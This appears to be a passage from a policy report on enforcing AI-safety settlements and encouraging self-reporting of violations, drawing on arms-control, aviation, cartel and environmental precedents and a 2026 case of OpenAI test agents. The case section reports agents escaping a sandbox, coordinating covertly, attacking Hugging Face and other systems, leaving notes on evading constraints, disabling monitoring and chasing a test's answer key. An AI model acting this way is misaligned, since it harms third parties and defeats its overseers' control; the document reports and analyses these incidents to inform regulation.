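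The United States and Britain had never promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people, and NATO intervened because of his conduct in 2011. That distinction did not persuade other governments under pressure to disarm. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the nuclear deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Events like these make later negotiations harder for an enforcer, even if it has technically kept its promise.

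### Rules for the next settlement

If a breach is reported, the penalty should return unless somebody acts to stop it. This avoids the problem in Syria, where punishing a breach required a vote that Russia could block. In the settlement over the unmonitored agents, the company could agree in advance to a judgment for the full fine, which the court would hold. If the attorney general reported a breach and the judge did not rule within 60 days, the fine would fall due. The agreement should also set smaller penalties for smaller breaches, so that the attorney general does not have to choose between the full penalty and none, as the parties to the Iran deal did.

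The power to restore the penalty should expire when the violator has met the conditions, not on a fixed date. Snapback, the power to restore UN sanctions on Iran, had a fixed expiry date, so Britain, France and Germany had to use it in the middle of an argument about inspectors or lose it. An AI settlement could end after the evaluator has had 24 months of access, not counting any month in which access was interrupted.

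The enforcer should be able to take back some of the rewards. Iran regained tens of billions of dollars of frozen money in 2016, and reimposing sanctions could not recover what it had already spent. Lighter reporting duties or permission to use a model for a particular purpose are easier to withdraw than cash. The enforcer should also decide beforehand which reward it would withdraw for which breach, and withdraw last any reward given in exchange for inspectors' access. North Korea expelled international inspectors in December 2002, the month after the United States and its partners suspended fuel oil shipments.

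The enforcer should promise only what it can deliver. President Barack Obama never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor could leave it on his own. When talks on restoring the deal began in 2021, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and President Joe Biden could not give one. An attorney general can make the settlement a court order, which a successor could not abandon without a judge's permission. The order should list the steps that complete the deal, so that the company doesn't have to wonder, as Iraq did, whether any amount of cooperation would be enough.

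Losing inspection access should itself count as a breach, as it does in the draft settlement. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond Access* (2026) argues that the real test of nuclear safeguards comes when inspectors can't reach a site or the data stop arriving. The enforcer can then no longer prove any other violation. The IAEA cannot show that Iran has diverted uranium towards a weapon, and says only that it cannot rule this out. If a settlement required proof of a new lapse before the fine could be reinstated, the company could best protect itself by sending the evaluator home.

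Such a rule needs an exception for emergencies, because a company might have to close its systems for a week after a cyberattack. The company should have to prove the emergency to the judge and offer a substitute, such as supervised access to copies of the logs. Someone other than the company should hold those copies. When Iran cut back monitoring in 2021, it kept the camera recordings and said it would hand them over once sanctions ended, but the IAEA never received them.

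The duty to give access should also continue after the penalty. Iran had reserved the right to stop honouring the deal if sanctions returned, so the parties could not reimpose them without freeing Iran to end the extra inspections. The settlement should state that the company must still admit the evaluator after paying the fine. It could add a charge for each week the company keeps the evaluator out, so that the company still has a reason to let the evaluator back in once it has paid the original fine.

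## Making it worthwhile to report one's own violations

The settlements discussed so far begin after somebody has caught the violator. An enforcer can also announce in advance how it will treat companies that report their own violations. Such a rule matters most where inspectors see little, because the company may be the only one that knows about the violation.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, economists at Harvard Law School, worked out when a rule of this kind succeeds in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). It is the comparison that faced South Africa's amnesty applicants, without the cost of disclosure itself. If r is the penalty for reporting, F the fine for staying silent and p the chance that the enforcer catches a silent violator, the violator reports if

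r ≤ p × F

Suppose the enforcer has a 20 percent chance of detecting a violation and the fine is $50 million. A company that stays silent then pays $10 million on average, so any reporting penalty below $10 million makes reporting worthwhile. If the enforcer sets the reporting penalty just under $10 million, deterrence hardly changes, because a company deciding whether to break the rule expects to lose about $10 million either way. The enforcer also learns of violations it would otherwise have missed 80 percent of the time, and has to investigate only the companies that haven't reported.

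The same arithmetic shows why a free pardon is usually too generous. If breaking the rule saves the company $3 million and reporting costs nothing, the company can break the rule, report it and keep the money. The penalty for a self-reported violation should therefore be higher than the company's gain and lower than the expected cost of staying silent, here between $3 million and $10 million.

Sometimes no such penalty exists. The company that saves $300,000 by dropping the monitoring of some agents risks SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. If the enforcer would catch it one time in five, the expected fine for staying silent is $200,000, so any reporting penalty low enough to be worth paying would leave the company with a gain. If an evaluator raises the chance of detection to one half, the expected fine rises to $500,000, and a reporting penalty of $400,000 would remove the gain and still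 be worth paying. An enforcer that loses its evaluator will therefore also receive fewer confessions.

### What the model leaves out

The model omits the cost of disclosure, which for a company often includes a lawsuit from victims. Suppose victims would win $7.5 million on average if they learned of the violation in the first example. Staying silent then has an expected cost of 20 percent of $57.5 million, or $11.5 million. Reporting costs the penalty plus the full $7.5 million, so the company will report only if the penalty is below $4 million. Damage to the company's reputation has the same effect but is harder to estimate.

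If leniency is available only once, a company that expects to commit more violations may save its confession for a worse violation. It may also be reluctant to report if it expects inspectors to watch it more closely afterwards.

The model also assumes that violators know about their violations. An AI developer may not, and it can avoid finding out by testing less. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Arnold and Llerena see the same risk in laws that require companies to report what their risk assessments find but set no minimum standard for the assessments. A reward for reporting therefore needs to be combined with a separate duty to look for violations and a penalty for failing to do so.

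### Pilots and NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, responded by inviting reports of such near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend them, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA's analysts may phone the pilot for more detail. They then remove anything that identifies the pilot and send back a dated slip as proof of filing. The FAA sees only the anonymous version. NASA has received more than a million reports and has never exposed a reporter's identity, according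 to the newsletter TinyFish.

If the FAA learns of the violation another way, the pilot can produce the slip. The agency may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension on certain conditions. The pilot must have filed within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

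Immunity clearly matters to pilots. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA promised it to anyone who reported a near collision. Reports rose sharply, then fell after the promise ended. It is much harder to show that NASA's system has prevented accidents. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but airliners also got better radar, as well as alarms that warn of approaching ground, which the FAA made compulsory after the same TWA crash. Voluntary reports can't settle the question, because nobody knows how many incidents pilots don't report.

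Few other schemes offer as much protection. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compared eleven American systems for reporting accidents, drug side effects and security breaches. They list four with some protection from civil liability, of which only NASA's also protects reporters from the regulator. They add that even systems with such protections may receive too few reports, and recommend that AI developers be required to report the most severe events and have a voluntary channel for the rest.

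### Cartels and the race to confess

Companies that fix prices hide it well, and the US Justice Department has offered leniency to those that confess since 1978. Hardly any did until August 1993, when the department made the terms predictable. The first member of a cartel to confess before an investigation begins now escapes prosecution automatically, along with the executives who cooperate. Companies that confess later have to bargain. After the change, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

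A count of applications can't show whether fewer companies fix prices, because nobody sees the cartels that escape detection. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Nathan Miller, 2009) tests this indirectly. If leniency helps the department catch existing cartels, discoveries should jump when the policy begins. If it also discourages new ones, discoveries should then fall below their old level, because fewer cartels would be left to find. The department's cases from 1985 to 2005 followed that pattern. Miller's estimates imply that the rate at which cartels formed fell by about 59 percent and the rate of detection rose by about 62 percent.

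These are the best numbers available for any self-reporting scheme, but they come from a single policy change, and the department was also seeking heavier fines and prison terms in the 1990s. They also depend on each cartel member's fear that another will confess first. That fear is usually absent from AI violations, because a developer that skips its safety checks normally does so alone.

An enforcer can create a similar race by offering leniency to a company only if it reports its violation before anyone else does, including its employees, its evaluator, its cloud provider and the victims. Protecting whistleblowers then encourages companies as well as employees to report, since a manager who thinks an engineer may call the attorney general has a reason to call first.

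The cartel programme also suggests that lawsuits can discourage confession when they cost more than the fine. A company that confessed used to be liable for three times the damage that it and its partners had caused. In 2004 Congress limited this to the actual damage from the company's own sales, provided it helped the victims with their lawsuits. In many other countries applications for leniency fell by more than half in the later 2010s, and competition lawyers often blame the growth of private damages claims.

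### Leniency for those already caught

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, American prosecutors criminally charge a company, postpone the case for a few years and drop it if the company keeps its promises. Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said in 2021 that between 10 and 20 percent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. That figure is concerning, but it doesn't prove that the agreements fail, because large banks and manufacturers deal with prosecutors more often than small firms do, and no one has a good comparison with similar companies that were convicted.

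How prosecutors treat a breach is more revealing. Ericsson, a Swedish telecoms company, signed an agreement over bribery in 2019 and then failed to hand over evidence it had promised. It pleaded guilty in 2023 and paid more than $200 million. Boeing fared better. In 2024 the US Justice Department found that the company had broken its 2021 agreement over the 737 MAX by failing to build the compliance programme it had promised. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms, and the department then settled for a new agreement without a conviction.

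Leniency of this kind weakens the incentive to report. If companies learn that those caught hiding a violation can negotiate the $50 million fine down to $20 million, the expected fine for staying silent falls from $10 million to $4 million. A company that would pay a $5 million penalty for reporting will then stay silent. An enforcer should therefore give a company that came forward clearly better terms than one that an evaluator caught, however helpful the caught company becomes afterwards.

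### Proposals for AI companies

Researchers had adapted these ideas to AI before the incidents of 2026. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards and does not punish anyone. It estimated the hub's cost at $10 million to $25 million a year and suggested that companies that report should get fuller access to everyone else's reports. Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to pay in advance and get the money back gradually for taking part in good faith. In 2025, Gailmard and colleagues recommended a safe harbour for companies that report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent or guilty of misconduct.

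In August 2026, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an alliance of more than 120 organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes its terms. Members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90. They would also report some near misses and preserve prompts, records of what the agents did, and credentials. A company that thought its agent was in a simulation would still have to report.

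SAFE adopts NASA's confidentiality but lacks its legal protection. The draft leaves regulators and affected parties with all their legal rights, so a victim's lawyer could demand the records a member has preserved. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises neutral governance, but the draft names no government body to hold the data. Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance.

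GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, recommends that governments test safe harbours for early and candid reports, include near misses in the compulsory rules, and have independent investigators examine serious cases. These aims conflict, because pilots confess to NASA only when their reports are anonymous, and an investigator needs to know which company to investigate.

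The federal government has changed its approach quickly. In October the White House's AI task force warned developers to report and fix incidents or face unspecified consequences. In November, according to an unnamed official cited in Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, it advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months because the old thresholds for taking action might discourage companies from sharing information. A presidential memorandum in December gave agencies a year to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats by easing liability, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) reports. The easing also covers incidents that companies aren't legally required to disclose, but they must still clean up and prevent a recurrence, according to the Korean report *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026).

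A 12-month limit on liability gives a company little protection unless it permanently covers whatever the company reports during those months, since the government can usually seek a fine for years afterwards. A task force that reversed itself between October and November could do so again. A federal promise also would not bind California or the European Commission.

### Why the honest company gets the inspectors

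In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the enforcer investigates only the companies that stay silent. In July 2026 Arnold and Llerena warned that companies that volunteer information could instead face more scrutiny, and Anthropic's experience that autumn fits their description.

Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Another model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the department in early October, and that the police complained of a two-month delay. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes how the White House responded to Anthropic's reports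 in October by demanding immediate disclosure. The demand applied to every developer, but Anthropic got the headlines, while a rival that had never searched its logs for such incidents had nothing to explain. Hoefer adds that a candid report, with its account of what engineers knew and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit anonymous or combined reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem early. This works less well for AI than for aviation. An anonymous report from an airline pilot could have come from any of tens of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so engineers at the others could probably guess which one was involved. Kolt and colleagues accept that limit and would hide names from competitors and outside experts, but let a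 government body that can keep secrets see them.

It would help more to direct scrutiny at companies that report few incidents for the number of agents they run. An agency could require every large developer to file on the same dates, and require those with nothing to report to sign a statement describing how they looked. The agency could then compare each company's incidents with its number of agents, and first audit companies that run hundreds of thousands of agents but have found no incidents.

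Environmental regulation offers some evidence that rewarding self-reporting can work. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived the punitive part of its fines for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) they found that facilities that reported themselves went on to comply better, and that regulators then inspected them less. Such facilities may be better run to begin with, and Short and Toffel tried to account for this but could not entirely rule it out. AI companies have so far had little reason to expect fewer inspections in return for disclosure.

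### Does a safe harbour license negligence?

One objection is that a developer will spend less on safety if it knows it can avoid punishment by reporting violations promptly. The case of Southwest Airlines shows that this can happen. The FAA has a scheme that lets airlines, as opposed to pilots, avoid fines by disclosing their own violations. In March 2007 Southwest disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without compulsory checks for cracks in the fuselage. An FAA supervisor who was close to the airline accepted the report and let the aircraft keep flying for days before anyone checked them. Two FAA inspectors told Congress, and the agency then proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

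Southwest's disclosure should not have earned protection while the violation continued. Existing schemes exclude certain conduct, which deals with most of the objection, and the same exclusions would suit AI developers.

| Not covered | Existing example | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | NASA's scheme protects only inadvertent violations | Switching off monitoring to speed up training |
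| Concealment | Cartel members must give full and honest cooperation | Deleting logs, or leaving known incidents out of the report |
| Repetition | Pilots lose the waiver if the FAA has found a violation in the past five years | The same monitoring failure a second time |
| Serious harm | The EPA excludes violations that cause serious actual harm | Deaths, or major damage to a hospital or power grid |
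| Victims' claims | Cartel members that confess still pay for the damage they caused | The owner of a hacked system can still sue |

Ordinary carelessness remains covered, as it must, because an enforcer most needs reports from careless companies. The reporting penalty keeps carelessness from being profitable. The EPA keeps the right to collect whatever a company saved by breaking the rules, even when it waives the rest of the fine. An AI regulator could likewise collect what a developer saved by skipping monitoring.

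Leaving victims free to sue is fair to them, and it has political support. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told AI companies in September that the government "cannot absolve you of responsibility". But the prospect of paying damages again gives companies a reason to stay silent. Legislators could weaken that reason by barring plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence while still letting them demand the underlying logs. They could also copy the cartel rule and limit the damages a reporting company pays to the harm it caused.

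The safe harbour's limits can also discourage reporting. A company that discovers a lapse may not know whether a court would call it intentional, and one careless message from an engineer could make its report an unprotected admission. If protection is all or nothing, the company's lawyers will advise silence in doubtful cases. An enforcer can avoid this by offering a smaller reduction, say a third off the fine, to any company that reports before it is caught but turns out to fall outside the safe harbour. A company should lose the whole discount only if its report conceals something.

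## A worked case: OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the conduct of its AI agents, and built part of its case on incidents that OpenAI had reported. In the four months before the suit, officials learned about the agents from a victim, an invited evaluator, a subpoena and OpenAI's publications. Anyone choosing a response has to judge which of those sources would provide less information after a penalty.

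### What outsiders learned in July

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet connection. They escaped through a software flaw that nobody had known about and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

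Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had broken in, but it did not know whose. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. Until then the public knew only what Hugging Face had worked out from its own records.

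Fortune (2026) reported that by 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page technical report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first announcement and promised more in the coming weeks. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August, asking the company to preserve eleven categories of material and not to punish whistleblowers (Iowa Attorney General's office, 2026). They also cited press reports of earlier warnings. According to those reports, one agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests.

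The same attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it could run one safely. That demand could backfire, because developers use such tests to find out how dangerous a model is. A company that stopped running them would know less about its models and have less evidence to show an evaluator. Requiring better containment and monitoring during the tests would address the danger without losing as much of that knowledge.

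### Why the law may not have required a report

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in July. The break-in caused none of the harms that SB 53 lists, so OpenAI had to report it only if the agents' conduct met the law's conditions for deception. Arnold and Llerena examined whether it did. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, which might count as deception, but they may just have used every means available to finish the task. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skill. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident show materially increased catastrophic risk, since nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited.

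An official could settle these points only by investigating, but officials rely on incident reports to learn what to investigate. OpenAI may therefore have owed California no report when it explained the break-in.

Fortune (2026) reported on 25 August that OpenAI had asked California for a stricter law that would require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, along with stronger cybersecurity. An enforcer can use that request, because OpenAI would find it awkward to tell a judge that a duty it had recommended for the whole industry was unreasonable for itself.

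### What METR learned by invitation

METR's account of the attack, "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attorneys general had written that the agents wanted to steal an answer key, and Hugging Face's investigation had pointed the same way. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. This affects the remedy, because locking the answers away more securely would not have removed that motive.

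In October METR published "Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems", a review of OpenAI's defences. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks with deep access to the system that OpenAI used on 21 July to watch its internal agents. They found gaps in it. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

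OpenAI wrote the same month, in "How we detect frontier model misalignment", that it now monitors every such run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks of invited access had exposed a specific gap that a state demanding documents could have taken many months to find. But METR tested the July system, so its review can't show how well the new monitoring works.

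OpenAI had also published a long account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August. In one heading, the company concedes that guardrails it uses on its released products would have detected the attack as unsafe. It promises tighter network limits, automated security tests, a central process for responding to incidents, and monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

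### Incidents that came out months later

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (October 2026). Most of these cases therefore happened before the attack on Hugging Face, and the public learned of them only months later.

In one incident in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

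How badly OpenAI behaved depends on when its staff first knew about the breach. If they found it in September while searching old logs, the failure was in monitoring, and a penalty for late notice would discourage other companies from searching. If they knew in June, they left a government unaware for three months that an intruder had been in its health system. Neither Australia nor METR's published work has supplied the internal messages and logs that could show when they knew.

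### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. His office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and added that it was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation 47 days after the subpoena.

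The suit relies on two older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The California Attorney General's office, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state calls this fraudulent because OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during these tests. According to Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted report *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state also accuses OpenAI of not running the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for.

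Neither claim depends on whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in. Choosing the Unfair Competition Law also gave California more time, because the state has four years to sue under that law but may have only one to seek a fine under SB 53.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger they create. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he also asks for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

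The size of the penalty depends on how the judge counts violations. One violation for each of 80 incidents would cost the two defendants 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000 in total. But California judges can count each misleading communication separately. In 2020 one did so in a surgical mesh case and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million, which an appeal court later cut to $302 million. If the judge counts OpenAI's assurances to the public in the same way, the penalty could be hundreds of times larger than $400,000.

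OpenAI told the office of California Attorney General Bonta that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

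OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort since July. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) quotes a spokesperson who listed a detailed technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards, and a framework for finding and disclosing further cases. The spokesperson said the suit seemed to "single out" OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

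The complaint about being singled out has some merit. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests, and Google and Meta have confirmed similar incidents. But none of those companies is known to have lost track of hundreds of agents for days while the agents attacked another firm, and California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Still, if the other laboratories never receive a subpoena, their lawyers may conclude that the state pursues whichever company gets the most headlines.

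### Evidence that OpenAI supplied

Much of what California knows came from OpenAI or from people OpenAI gave access to. The state's figures for how many agents took part match those METR published after OpenAI gave it access. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that Bonta also cited two OpenAI publications from the autumn. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

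A lawyer at a rival laboratory could reasonably advise publishing less, because Bonta would have had a weaker case if OpenAI had refused METR's request, issued only one paragraph about the break-in and never studied its own monitoring.

But the suit's main claims concern assurances OpenAI gave before the break-in and safeguards it allegedly lacked, not disclosure itself. OpenAI's disclosure was also far from complete. It explained one attack at length but published only 27 incidents, about a third of those it later admitted to, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the 27 were typical. The more than 50 others may be trivial, or OpenAI may have used a broader definition when it answered the state. Bonta can't check either possibility without the list. Inspectors in Syria had the same trouble checking Assad's declaration.

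Both sides therefore have a point, and an enforcer can treat published incidents differently from those held back. Bonta could promise to seek no penalty for any incident that OpenAI published before his office asked about it, and the full penalty for any it held back. Other developers would then have a reason to publish early. But at $5,000 an incident for the two defendants together, holding back 53 incidents would cost OpenAI only $265,000, so the penalty would have to be much higher for the promise to make much difference.

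He also had the narrower option of asking a judge to enforce an investigative subpoena, which California's attorney general can do when a company does not comply. A dispute confined to the list of incidents would have involved no accusation of fraud and might have produced the list sooner. A full lawsuit lets the state demand far more, including testimony from staff, but it gives OpenAI's lawyers more to contest.

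### What changed after the suit

OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors on the day of the suit. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors' staff will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangements cover a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes between the two sides, and a waiting period before assessors publish.

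Many safety researchers were disappointed, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported two days later. The pilot gives evaluators less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI described the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The suit came too late to explain the retreat. The investigation was under way throughout the negotiations and might explain it, but so might cost and security.

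On 22 November OpenAI published "Perplexity and Intelligence", a record of how well its base models had predicted text over the years. Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign. Outsiders learned a good deal from it about how fast OpenAI's models are improving, but it contained nothing about the missing incidents.

By early December, less than three weeks after the suit, there was no evidence that OpenAI had cut or increased its disclosures or its evaluators' access in response. The assessors' first reports will be the best early indication, particularly if they record which requests OpenAI refused and what it redacted. Another indication is the rate at which OpenAI publishes incidents. The public total seems to have risen from 19 in mid-October to 27 in mid-November. If it stops rising, OpenAI may have become more guarded or improved its containment, and only the assessors could tell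 which.

### Four possible responses

California has asked for both a penalty and a court order, but the case could end with a fine, an order, a settlement or nothing. The estimates below are rough judgments about OpenAI in particular. The percentages are guesses at how much of the evaluators' useful access the company would withdraw in the first year.

| Response | Access | Other developers | Victims | Sign that it is failing |
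|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Evaluators lose nothing; the state gains nothing | Little deterrence | Must sue for themselves, if they know they are victims | An outsider again discovers an attack before OpenAI does |
| Fine alone | 10 to 20 percent lost; little gained afterwards | Weak at $400,000, strong at hundreds of millions | No money from the penalty itself | Safety policies promise less, and fewer incidents appear in public |
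| Settlement with suspended penalties | Little lost; the full list within weeks | Moderate, if the state publishes the facts | Prompt notice and agreed compensation | An incident turns up that was not on the list, or a missed deadline brings no penalty |
| Court order with an independent monitor | 10 to 25 percent lost during the case; the most gained after it | Strong | Notice and restitution, perhaps years later | The monitor finds nothing while outsiders keep finding incidents |

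The estimated losses are modest, partly because OpenAI signed its agreements with the assessors while it was under investigation, and expelling them now would publicly break a commitment it says it made under the White House Accord. It also already faces suits from at least eight states over ChatGPT, so its lawyers had reason to be cautious long before November. The most likely loss is that employees talk less freely to assessors, since anything they say might reach a courtroom. In the earlier invented example, with four rivals watching, punishing was the better choice unless the chance of losing access was above one in two. The chance appears to be well below that for OpenAI, so the risk to METR's access is a poor reason for California to drop the case.

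**No action.** The best argument for leaving OpenAI alone is that, without a court order, it let METR investigate, fixed a gap METR found, and twice paused work that its business depends on. Those pauses probably cost more than a $400,000 fine would. But OpenAI did all this while fifteen attorneys general were threatening action and, from September, California was investigating, so its conduct is weak evidence of how it would behave without that threat. The agents' attacks in May, June and July happened when no enforcer was watching.

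Dropping the suit would also leave OpenAI to decide whether anyone learns about the unpublished incidents. OpenAI says it has notified the affected organisations, but Australia's experience shows how late such a notice can arrive, and nobody outside the company can check that every victim got one. Rivals would also see that a company whose agents escape its control and attack another firm can describe the event well and pay nothing.

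**A fine alone.** A penalty on this scale would hardly affect OpenAI unless the judge counted a large number of violations, and the money would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face. Restitution could help victims, but the state would have to prove what each one lost. Hugging Face might benefit more from a public finding of fault, which could help it in its own lawsuit.

Another problem is that if each admitted incident increases the fine, a company that searches its logs carefully pays more than one that doesn't. And since California's fraud claim rests on promises that OpenAI allegedly didn't keep, the easiest way to avoid another such claim is to promise less, for example by describing monitoring more vaguely in the safety framework that SB 53 requires. The case for a fine would be weaker if OpenAI's next Preparedness Framework dropped the word "continuous", or if other laboratories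 made similar changes to their policies.

A settlement with suspended penalties is the quickest way to get the list of incidents. OpenAI could hand over the date of each one, the organisations affected and the day its staff first knew, and the state could compare that account with Hugging Face's records and the assessors' findings. Bonta should read the list before he signs any release of claims, because he knows little about most of the 80-plus incidents.

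The suspended penalty would have to be large. Suppose OpenAI could save $30 million by leaving some training runs unmonitored, and the assessors had an even chance of noticing. The penalty would then need to exceed $60 million, or more than 12,000 violations at $5,000 each. The two sides could avoid arguing about the count by agreeing on a fixed sum. They could also agree to two years of the employee-level access that Altman pledged, with the whole penalty due if OpenAI ended that access early.

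California can settle only its own claims, so Bonta should invite the fifteen states that wrote in August to join. Otherwise OpenAI would hesitate to give him documents that Iowa might soon obtain. Rivals might still see a settlement as a reduced penalty, so California should insist on a published statement of what happened and who knew. An argument over whether OpenAI had cooperated "in good faith" would be an early sign that the settlement was failing.

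**A court order with an independent monitor.** A judge could order OpenAI to monitor all its agents and appoint someone to check that it does. OpenAI could not lawfully dismiss that person, so this is the only response that would be a legal duty instead of depending on OpenAI's consent. The order could also require OpenAI to notify, within days, any organisation whose systems its agents had entered. Other developers would probably fear a monitor more than any fine the state is likely to win, because a monitor reads internal messages and stays for years.

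Monitors have a mixed record. A 2011 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to hire outside assessors every two years. Its assessor reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working, although Facebook had known since 2015 that a researcher had passed millions of users' data to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. After a 2013 judgment over e-book prices, Apple spent much of its monitor's two-year term objecting to his fees and his requests for interviews. The Facebook example suggests that the court, rather than OpenAI, should choose the monitor, and that the monitor should test systems directly instead of relying on the company's descriptions.

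The court should not appoint METR, even though its staff know OpenAI's systems better than almost anyone outside the company. Every other laboratory would see an invited evaluator become an officer of the court, and would be more reluctant to invite one. The other drawback is that a contested case could take two years or more, and the state would depend on the voluntary programme until the case ended, unless a judge granted a temporary order.

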